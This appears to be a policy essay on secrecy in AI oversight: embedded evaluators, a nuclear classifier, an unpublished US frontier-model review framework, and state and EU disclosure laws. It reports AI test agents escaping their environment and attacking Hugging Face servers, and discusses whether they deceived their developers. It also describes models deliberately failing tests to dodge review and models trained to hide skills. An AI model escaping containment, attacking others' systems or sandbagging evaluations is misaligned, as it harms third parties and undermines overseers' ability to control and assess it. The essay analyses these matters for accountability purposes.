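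NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of the pledge. A narrow scope can matter more than a right to redact, because readers can see where a report was redacted but not what an evaluator would have found in a department it never entered.

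### The nuclear classifier

Some AI safeguards depend on secrets that neither the public nor most AI evaluators may see. In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing whether Anthropic's models could reveal dangerous nuclear information. NNSA and Anthropic then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into harmless and worrying ones. The aim is to answer a student who asks how a reactor works without telling anyone how to shape a bomb's core.

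The NNSA could not share its classified knowledge with a private company, and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations. So the agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that it could share, which Anthropic used to develop the classifier and test it on invented conversations. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had caught 94.8 per cent of the worrying conversations and raised no false alarms.

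A few hundred invented conversations are a small test. If about 150 of them were harmless and none set off a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be 2 per cent. At that rate, 20,000 of every million harmless nuclear questions would be wrongly flagged. Outsiders can check for false alarms fairly well by asking innocent questions and seeing what happens.

People without a nuclear clearance can't check whether the warning signs are the right ones. A list that left out an important step towards a bomb would produce the same high score, because the test conversations came from that list. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued that if a model never learned sensitive nuclear information, its failure to reveal any is little evidence that the testers were thorough.

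The NNSA has ample expertise and doesn't compete with Anthropic, but it is not an independent judge of the safeguard because it helped build it. Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory could be an independent judge. Britain and the United States have exchanged nuclear secrets since 1958, so the laboratory's scientists could write their own test questions and publish only the score.

### What makes a stand-in trustworthy

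A good overseer needs access, independence, expertise and the right to publish at least a verdict, and too little of one can make the others ineffective. The Joint Committee had excellent access and years of experience, but it wanted the programme to grow. Senator Wyden was independent and well informed, but he could not tell the public what he knew.

Independence is the weakest point of the new arrangements at AI companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would often have to withdraw from an audit. He also points out that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

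Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. But bank supervisors have more power than these evaluators, because the law lets them demand documents and order changes, and the bank can't make them leave. Even these powers don't guarantee independence. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had become too deferential to the banks where they worked.

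METR's reviews have repeatedly given the public information that Anthropic's own reports did not include, so Gyges goes too far if he means that METR's work is worthless. But METR has said that it had to assume Anthropic was answering its questions in good faith. Until laws that require outside audits take effect, a company that stopped acting in good faith could end the arrangement. A contract could at least let the evaluators announce that they had left and why.

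Expertise is harder for the public to judge than independence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent. Otherwise, a company could hire a friendly evaluator without anyone noticing. She accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. METR's November assessment only partly met her standard, because Anthropic controlled the evidence.

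When the evidence must stay secret, the overseer should still tell the public whether it agrees with the official claim, whether the hidden evidence makes things look better or worse than the public evidence does, and what it could not see. None of this would help anyone build a weapon or copy a model. In 2006, the surveillance court could have told the public that it had accepted a new and much broader meaning of "relevant" without naming a telephone company or a suspect.

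### How to check the overseers

Airports test their security by having inspectors try to carry fake weapons through it, and embedded evaluators could face a similar test. A separate body would agree with a company's board to plant 20 known faults, such as a monitoring system that skips some conversations or a model trained to hide a skill, and then count how many the evaluators found. A team that found 18 would deserve a good deal of trust, unlike one that found only six. Running the test at each of the three access levels would also show how much the extra access helps, which companies and evaluators now mostly argue about in the abstract. The test would not show whether evaluators who found a serious fault would dare to publish it.

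To test that, someone has to examine the withheld evidence later. Companies could deposit an unredacted copy of each review with an outside body, for release after a fixed time, except for any passage they could show was still dangerous. Independent experts would then check how often the withheld evidence contradicted the published verdict, and whether the mistakes usually favoured the company. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because it might help competitors, but openly available models have recently caught up with the leading ones in well under a year, so most of those passages should be safe to publish within two years.

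## The unpublished US rules for frontier AI models

In the summer of 2026, US officials gained a say in which AI models companies could release, when, and to whom. They published the order that started this but not the rules they now apply. Moynihan argued that the public cannot know the extent or content of regulation by secrecy. This case tests his claim on a technology that private companies own and sell.

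### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency would decide, after consulting other officials, how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". The government would share its assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

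The same agencies were to design a voluntary review. A developer could ask officials whether an upcoming model was covered and, if it was, let the government examine it for up to 30 days. The developer and the government would then choose "trusted partners" to get the model early, partly to help protect critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. The administration had earlier considered a 90-day review, according to an analysis on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles.

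Under the order, nothing in the section on frontier models may be read to "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But this clause limits only that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, such as the Commerce Department's control of exports. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company that felt coerced could not sue over a breach of the order itself.

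The public could read the order, but it is mostly instructions for writing rules later. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, pointed out that the order does not define a covered frontier model. It warned that the review could miss important models if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or officials had too little time. It also said that federal computer systems holding sensitive details about models would be a target for hackers.

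### The letter of 12 June

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to the company's statement, the government ordered it to suspend access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those it employed. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed in a later lawsuit. The company had no reliable way to exclude only foreign users in time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

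Like the letter Nvidia received in 2022, this one required a licence for named products without a published rule. Commerce had never before used its export powers to control access to an AI model.

Nearly everything the public learned about the reasons for the order came from Anthropic. The company said the letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern", in a statement quoted in Daring Fireball's *U.S. Government Directs Anthropic to Shut Down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials believed they had learned of a way around its safeguards. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter, but the government had not published it when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* examined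 the case.

Officials had a good reason to hide the weakness, since a description could have helped people exploit it. But they could still have explained how serious they thought the danger was and what Anthropic had to do to get the ban lifted. The order's exact wording also mattered. For example, export rules normally treat permanent US residents like citizens, but Anthropic's description of the order did not mention that exception.

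Three days later, in the Lawfare article *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) judged the legal authority plausible and the facts "murky". An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog was more doubtful about the law, because export rules restrict the release of technology to foreigners, and a customer who asks a model questions never receives its weights. Although a skilled rival might still imitate the model through distillation, the essay argues that selling a finished program does not count as releasing the technology inside it merely because a buyer could laboriously extract it, and that the same reasoning applies to a model.

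Rozenshtein had suggested that individual answers might count as controlled technology. The essay objects that the letter required a licence for the two models, not for particular answers, and did not specify which controlled goods those answers could help someone make. Lawyers normally argue about such questions while a rule is still a proposal, but Anthropic had an hour and a half.

The government soon let some unnamed trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and it lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the letter. A few days earlier, OpenAI had limited its own new models to trusted partners at the government's request. There was no public order for this, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026).

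It is hard to say what the 18 days achieved. If Anthropic used them to repair a serious weakness, the ban may have prevented some attacks. If officials had overestimated the weakness, customers lost a tool and nobody was safer for it. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, argues that the shutdown hurt people defending computer systems and angered Europeans. Anthropic's other models stayed online, so defenders lost only its newest tools. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece by a supporter of AI oversight, complained that officials had used the "least answerable instrument" they had instead of their own voluntary process.

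### GOLD EAGLE and the framework

On 14 July the White House announced GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse that the June order called for. It collects reports of software flaws from government and industry, decides which are most urgent and coordinates the repairs, but it can't order a company to fix anything. A body like this could be very useful when AI is finding flaws faster than volunteers can patch them.

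The White House did not name the companies taking part in GOLD EAGLE. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), it also had not specified which agency would run the initiative day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. The lack of detail about data protection is more worrying, because a central collection of unpatched flaws would attract attackers. Officials could have said in general terms who guards the collection and who audits those guards, and this would not have helped attackers.

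GOLD EAGLE depends on a 2015 law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. Those protections were due to expire on 30 September, and a senior official said that without them the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". Congress therefore had to decide whether to renew the law to support a programme whose terms, according to Protect Democracy, it had not seen.

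The agencies finished the review framework by their deadline at the start of August. A White House official confirmed this on 3 August but would not describe the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official said that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the rules. On 4 August, officials went through the final version with those three companies and others, including Meta and Nvidia, and those present agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Companies that were not invited did not see the final version.

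People briefed on the meetings described the framework to Axios the same day:

- It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition.
- It excludes open models, and nothing in it restricts such a model after release.
- During the 30-day review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and employees have limited access.
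- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Any harm from revealing these provisions should have begun on 4 August, but the public record contains no evidence of it.

The secrecy may also have made the review less effective. Companies that had not been briefed might not volunteer for a process they knew little about, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Officials were refusing to publish the framework but planned a public event later in August to promote it, according to the same report.

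### Sixty pages, all withheld

On 7 August Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, its legal authority and the names of the participating companies. It asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or the threshold. Only the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cyber policy, replied within ten days, and it said it needed more time because of limited resources.

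Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. The group says in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) that it favours rigorous testing of frontier models but wants to know how officials decide which ones to approve. That month it reached an agreement with the government about the records and narrowed its request. The government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

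The refusal came in a letter of 30 October, which Protect Democracy posted on its website with an index of the records. The government had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and said it could not release any part of them. The fullest account of the refusal is *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), by Bot Mutiny, a small news site.

| Records withheld | Pages | Date in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
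|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers only properly classified information, but the White House official implied in August that the framework was unclassified. The official may have been speaking loosely, but if the framework was already classified on 4 August, everyone who saw it at the meetings should have had a clearance. Officials may also have classified it later. The president's classification order allows this after someone has requested the document, but only under a senior official's direction.

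The letter warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This wording matches none of the standard classification levels, since Secret requires "serious" damage and Top Secret "exceptionally grave" damage. It may just be careless, but a court will want to know which level applies and who chose it.

The government based its Exemption 3 claim on the same 2015 law that supports GOLD EAGLE. That law protects cyber threat information that companies share with the government, so it is an odd basis for withholding rules that the government wrote. Exemption 4, which covers confidential business information, is more convincing for the messages about partners, because the government says it drew up the list from companies' confidential customer lists. That exemption would not justify withholding the criteria for choosing partners.

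Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations, legal advice and the president's communications with advisers. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975), the Supreme Court held that agencies cannot use the protection for deliberations to withhold final decisions that work as law. The government could reply that a voluntary framework is not law, so whether the review is really voluntary may matter in court as well as in politics.

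The first message clearing partners is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were deciding who could use unreleased models before they had settled the rules. For the legal authority behind the programmes, the government cited only the draft executive order, which includes a discussion with the Justice Department's legal advisers. The index lists nothing on the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

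As of early December, no ruling on these exemptions or later release of the records was publicly known. A judge could read the seven-page framework in private and order the government to release any harmless parts.

### Why officials might want secrecy

The government has defended itself mainly by listing exemptions, but it could argue more persuasively that its tests would be much less useful if developers knew the questions. Suppose a model is covered if it scores 60 per cent, and a new one scores 63. A developer that wanted to avoid the review could train the model to fail a few of the known questions, lowering its score to 59 without making it any less dangerous. The tests may also use real software flaws that nobody has fixed, which publishing the tests would reveal.

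Secrecy could also protect a head start for defenders, since a published list of trusted partners would show thieves where to find unreleased models. The White House had good reason to want a head start. Banks, utilities and other industries were hurrying to catch up with models that can find and exploit weaknesses, according to Egypt Independent's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026), a CNN report. Open models trail the leading ones at hacking by only a few months, so even a few weeks of early access would be a substantial part of the time defenders have. Under the June order, however, the government gets the first 30 days of access, and the partners get the model only afterwards.

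The government could add that the companies making frontier models have read the framework. A secret rule is most unfair to people who have to obey it without knowing what it is, and the leading companies don't have that problem. Officials may also want to revise the framework quickly as models improve, without a public dispute each time.

These are good reasons for hiding the test questions and perhaps the partners' names. They are weaker reasons for hiding the threshold, since developers need it to know whether the review applies to them, although the order does let officials share the results with developers. They don't explain why the public can't read an official version of what leaked in August, since knowing that the review lasts 30 days or that somebody keeps a log wouldn't help anyone cheat on a test or steal a model.

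More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the president to publish the framework, according to Semafor. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), conceded that "there may be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions". The government could publish the rules and black out the rest, as Dennis Thompson's principle would suggest, but in October it said it could not separate any part for release.

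### Who was left out

According to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, only participating technology companies, such as Microsoft and Google, would know the rules' details. This helps them commercially as well as legally. A large company can plan a launch around the review, while a start-up with a nearly finished model has to guess whether the review applies to it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that American allies also had to guess whether foreign governments could be trusted partners, because the administration would not tell the press.

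Some of these questions were still open in October. In another Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. A British official deciding whether to rely on early access to American models would need an answer to the last question.

Companies that release open models avoid the review, which saves them up to a month's delay. Protect Democracy says that volunteers who maintain open-source software seem to have no way to become trusted partners, although their programs often run inside the infrastructure that the June order is meant to protect. The volunteers may get some help through GOLD EAGLE, since some unnamed open-source organisations take part in it.

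Excluding open models is also a strange choice on safety grounds, because a company can switch off a closed model after release, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall an open one. The best defence of the exclusion is that most leading open models are Chinese, and their developers would be unlikely to volunteer for an American government review. Officials could have made that argument openly, but the public learned of the exclusion only through a leak.

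An incident at OpenAI suggests what outside experts could contribute. In July, AI agents that the company was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on how its safeguards had failed. Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis the same day. They traced the behaviour of about 1,200 agents and found that some 700 had joined the attack.

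Protect Democracy contrasts these reports with the government's silence and notes that evaluators can't tell whether the federal review tests for this kind of failure. The leaked outline gives some reason for concern, because if companies submit models shortly before public release, the review will come too late to prevent an accident during earlier internal testing. Officials may have dealt with this elsewhere in the seven pages, but the researchers who know most about the incident can't check.

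### Does the case fit Moynihan's thesis?

The table applies the four questions used earlier to classification and other forms of secrecy.

| Measure | Binds private people? | Rule published? | Reasons? | Appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June export letter | Yes, Anthropic; its customers lost access too | No | No details, according to Anthropic | A Commerce under secretary; little court review |
| Review framework | Not formally | No, though an outline leaked | None published | None known |
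| Benchmark and threshold | Only through the framework | No | Results shared with developers "as appropriate" | None known |
| GOLD EAGLE | No | Its purpose, but not its terms | General ones | None known |

Like other is-informed letters, the June letter fits the thesis well, except that the company knew it was being regulated. Anthropic told the public the same day. Its customers knew they had lost access and that the government was responsible, but not why.

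The framework is a shallow secret, since the public knew from the June order that it would exist. But the public doesn't know how many models officials have reviewed under it, whether they asked for changes, or which organisations got early access. A hospital might never learn that its software supplier had used an unreleased model for weeks while a competing supplier had not. How officials apply the framework is close to what Moynihan meant by the extent of regulation, and publishing the seven pages alone would not reveal it. The government would also have to publish regular totals, such as the number of models reviewed and the number delayed.

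OpenAI's agreement in June to limit its release may be the hardest case to inspect. The government requested the limit, and no public order followed. A freedom of information request can produce only records that exist, and an agreement made by phone may leave very few. Most public knowledge of the wider system came from company statements and anonymous sources, which supports Sagar's view that democracies depend heavily on leaks to expose secret power.

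### How voluntary is the review?

The word "voluntary" accurately describes the order. No known rule requires a company to submit a model, and the order expressly avoids creating one. Taking part also gives developers benefits such as advice from officials who may know about threats they don't.

The other evidence suggests that companies are under pressure to take part. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department showed that it could shut down a company's best models in an evening. A company thinking of declining a review would have to wonder whether it might receive a similar letter. The June ban was shorter than the 30-day review, but Anthropic could not have known on 12 June that it would end so soon. The analysis on Mondaq concludes that taking part may be close to mandatory in practice, and Conner calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system.

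Allen says the administration had already retaliated against AI companies for limiting how officials could use their technology, referring to the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A court in California called one such label unconstitutional retaliation in August, but an appeals court upheld another in September, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Even so, a cautious executive might submit a model just to avoid a similar dispute.

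The best evidence that reviews are voluntary would be a leading company declining one, releasing its model on schedule and suffering no consequences. Because the government won't name the participants, outsiders can't tell whether this has happened. On current evidence, "voluntary" is legally accurate but probably misleading in practice for Anthropic and OpenAI, and more accurate for smaller developers whose models don't worry the government.

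### China's draft list

On 16 October China published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would restrict companies that deploy listed models overseas but not foreign customers who use a model through a website or an app. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry gave preventing misuse as one reason for the controls and said most AI technology would stay freely exportable.

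A Chinese company can therefore check whether a proposed control covers its chatbot before the final list takes effect. Anthropic got no such warning of the American letter, which stopped the same kind of remote access that the Chinese draft leaves unrestricted. However, China already requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

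This comparison is a little unfair to the United States, which also publishes its ordinary export lists. The Chinese list doesn't show how officials will decide individual applications, and they may favour some companies as easily as American officials could favour some trusted partners. But China, which competes with the United States in AI and has its own secrets to protect, still names the technologies it wants to control without explaining how to build them.

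## What AI developers must publish and what they may withhold

The public would still know little about what frontier models can do even if the White House published its framework. The companies that build these models run most of the tests and own the results, which the public mostly can't get through freedom of information requests. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have therefore passed laws that require the largest developers to disclose some of what they know.

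### What companies hold back

The most important information companies withhold is about models they haven't released. They often use a new model internally for months before selling it. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) expect these internal models to be more capable than the public ones and sometimes to run with fewer safeguards. They also think the gap may grow as companies use AI to speed up their own research.

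Companies also say little about their training methods, and they usually publish summaries of safety tests without most of the underlying evidence. For instance, the examples that Anthropic withheld from its August risk report lowered METR's opinion of the company's monitoring.

Much of this can qualify as a trade secret, because the legal definition is very broad. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) says it could include a list of failed experiments, or the bare fact that a company has achieved a certain capability. Although citizens have little use for a training method, they have good reason to want to know if a company is running a model that could help someone make a pathogen. The company may be able to call that a trade secret too.

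### Four sets of rules

The three American laws share most of their wording. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it puts most duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they test for and reduce catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, for example through a cyberattack that the model carries out without human supervision.

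The EU's AI Act sets duties in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice gives companies one way to meet them. Companies that don't sign the code, as Meta refused to do in 2025, must show in some other way that they comply. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, was written on the assumption that it would cover only 5 to 15 companies, but the experts who led the drafting warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the threshold.

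| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | Yes, since January | No, starts 1 January 2027 | No, starts 1 January 2027; framework and audits a year later | Yes; enforceable since August |
| Who has most of the duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | The same | The same | Providers of the most capable models on the EU market |
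| What the public gets | Safety framework; summary of risk tests with each new model | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries, if needed to assess or reduce the risk |
| What only officials get | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | The same | The same | A full report on each model; incident reports |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
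| Who decides what to redact | The company | The company | The company, but an auditor sees the original | The company, but the EU's AI Office sees the original |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year | No yearly audit, but outsiders usually test the model |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
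| Whistleblowers | Protects safety staff | No special protection | Protects safety staff, and anyone who reports a violation in good faith | General EU whistleblower law |

Of the three state laws, only California's is binding as of December 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July. Developers' duties under EU law began in August 2025, but the Commission could not demand information or recall a model until a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

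The American laws give the public a clearer right to information than the EU code does, but they require companies to tell officials much less. A company that signs the code must send the AI Office a report on each model, with no redactions except those that national security laws require. The report includes all the relevant test results, at least five random samples of what the model did in each test, and the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months. In California, officials mostly get the same information that companies publish on their websites.

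The main exception in the state laws is for internal models. A company must publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available to others. For models it uses itself, it must write a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk and send it to the state, normally every three months. New York's law expressly lets officials share these summaries with other agencies, while the sharing clauses in California's and Illinois's laws mention incident reports but not these summaries. Arnold and Llerena point out that a warning in such a summary is much less useful if it stays in a state office with limited authority.

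The American fines are small for companies of this size. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than half an hour, whereas the EU could fine it up to $600 million. A lawsuit by a state attorney general might worry the company more than the fine, because the suit could bring internal documents into court.

California's act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A contract the public never sees could therefore override a developer's duty to disclose. This exception matters more now that federal officials review models under terms they won't publish.

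### When redactions empty a report

All three states let a company remove whatever is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe each redaction and justify it, but only as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting. It must also keep the original for five years.

Hattingh sees two ways this could go wrong. First, a company might redact honestly and still leave the public with nothing useful. If it invents a much cheaper way to test a model for dangerous abilities, and a competitor could copy the method from the basic idea alone, the company could lawfully black out its whole account of the test. Nobody outside the company could then judge whether the test was any good. Second, a company might call something a trade secret because it is embarrassing. Courts usually settle such claims only after somebody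 challenges them, so the redaction stands until then.

Hattingh was writing about draft bills in September 2025, and two of the final laws are weaker than the drafts on access to unredacted frameworks. The New York and Illinois drafts would have let the attorney general ask for the unredacted framework. The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no such clause, although it lets the state's new AI office write rules that would require companies to send it their frameworks. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, even the audit report that officials receive contains the company's redactions.

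The Illinois auditors will see the unredacted material. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) reports that Illinois is the first state to require such audits. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor also checks compliance with the redaction rules, so it could report that a company had hidden too much. Hattingh doubts that an auditor with so much else to check would spend time arguing about trade secrets. He is probably right about borderline cases, but an auditor should notice if a company has blacked out a failed test.

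An attorney general could also sue over an unnecessary redaction, since the published document would not comply with the law. But she would first have to suspect that the redaction was unnecessary. People face the same difficulty with deep secrets in government.

### Could a stronger law count as taking property?

Broad redaction rights may also make it harder to pass better disclosure laws later. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and American courts treat trade secrets as property. A law that forces a company to publish a trade secret can destroy its value. Whether that counts as a taking depends largely on whether the company had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" that the information would stay secret.

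The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides, some of it under a legal promise of confidentiality. The Supreme Court held that publishing the data covered by the promise would be a taking. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after Congress withdrew the promise.

In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette ingredients. Nobody had promised the tobacco companies secrecy, but the court thought they could expect it because the law had traditionally let them keep their ingredients secret. Hattingh fears that AI companies will make the same argument and cite today's redaction clauses as evidence.

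The danger is probably smaller for AI than for tobacco, because a cigarette recipe may stay valuable for decades, while open models have recently matched leading closed ones in well under a year. If a state announced in 2028 that it would no longer protect certain safety information about future models, *Monsanto* suggests that companies could not reasonably expect to keep that information secret for models they created afterwards. Within a year or two, the new rule would cover nearly every important model. The tobacco case makes this less certain, so it would still be safer to settle the question now.

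Hattingh proposes an exception and a procedure. Under the exception, a company could not use trade secrecy to hide information that the public needs in order to understand a catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. The company could still redact the same information if publishing it would endanger the public. The procedure would work like this:

1. The company sends the attorney general its redactions and its reasons for them.
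2. The attorney general checks them against the legal standard.
3. If she objects to one, the company can defend it or suggest another way to disclose what matters.
4. The company publishes the corrected version.

Similar arrangements already exist elsewhere. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals require companies to justify secrecy claims, and members of the public can petition the government to challenge those claims. California denies trade-secret protection to some health and safety data.

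This is a good remedy for redactions, but it wouldn't stop a company from writing a vague framework. A company that says only that it "uses a range of expert tests" has nothing to redact. New York handles this slightly better than California because it requires companies to describe their methods "in detail". A state could go further by listing facts every report must include, such as the score that triggers extra safeguards and the model's own score.

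### The July 2026 incident

Hugging Face announced a break-in at its servers on 16 July 2026, and five days later OpenAI said its own agents were responsible. The agents were based on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, and OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards to test their hacking ability. Arnold and Llerena found that the state laws arguably would not have required OpenAI to report the incident.

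California's was the only state law in force that month, though the other two define a reportable incident identically. It covers four kinds of event:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

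Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could apply. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability, not deception, so the exception for tests probably doesn't apply. It is less clear that the agents deceived anyone. They may just have used every means they had to complete the task, and in July the public didn't know whether they had tried to hide their actions.

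Arnold and Llerena think it would be hardest to show that the incident demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, because it caused so little harm. This part of the case for reporting seems stronger than they think. The statute's examples of how a catastrophe might happen include an unsupervised cyberattack and a model that evades its developer's control, and OpenAI's agents did both on a small scale. But a company's lawyers could reasonably disagree, and the company makes the first decision about whether to report.

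A report would not have revealed much anyway. California requires it to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The report is exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, officials will publish an anonymized yearly summary, but the law covers so few companies that officials may have to leave out most of the details to avoid identifying them.

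The EU code would have produced a fuller account. It gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, even if nobody is injured. They must describe the chain of events, and later the root cause and any safeguards that failed. They must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The act itself requires companies to tell the AI Office about serious incidents, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* notes. It is less certain that this duty covers an accident involving a model not yet on sale in Europe, though under the code companies should manage risks throughout a model's development. These reports, like California's, go to officials, so the European public would not necessarily have learned more than the Californian public.

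The public learned what happened because the companies chose to disclose it. OpenAI's technical report in August went far beyond what California could have required. But the agents had attacked another company, which had already announced the breach. If they had damaged only OpenAI's own servers, outsiders might never have heard about it. Voluntary disclosure is also unfair to a company that explains its accident, because it gets more criticism than one that stays quiet.

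Arnold and Llerena want companies to report unexpected events that reveal a dangerous capability or a failed safeguard, even if no one was hurt. That is better than the present rule. If airlines had to report only crashes, United would have had no duty to report its near miss in 1974. Officials would have more reports to read, but they could accept brief ones at first and ask for details when an event looked serious. New York could make some of these changes without a new statute, because its AI office may consider requiring more information after an incident.

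### Employees who speak up

An employee may be the only person who can tell the state that a company has left something out. California bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public, or a violation of the act. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel for complaints and tell each complainant every month what they have done in response.

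California's special whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the company's databases and discovers that someone has deleted alarming test results probably doesn't qualify. She would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is illegal, but she may not know whether the deletion broke any law. The Illinois General Assembly copied California's special protections, and its final act also covers any employee who reports a violation in good faith.

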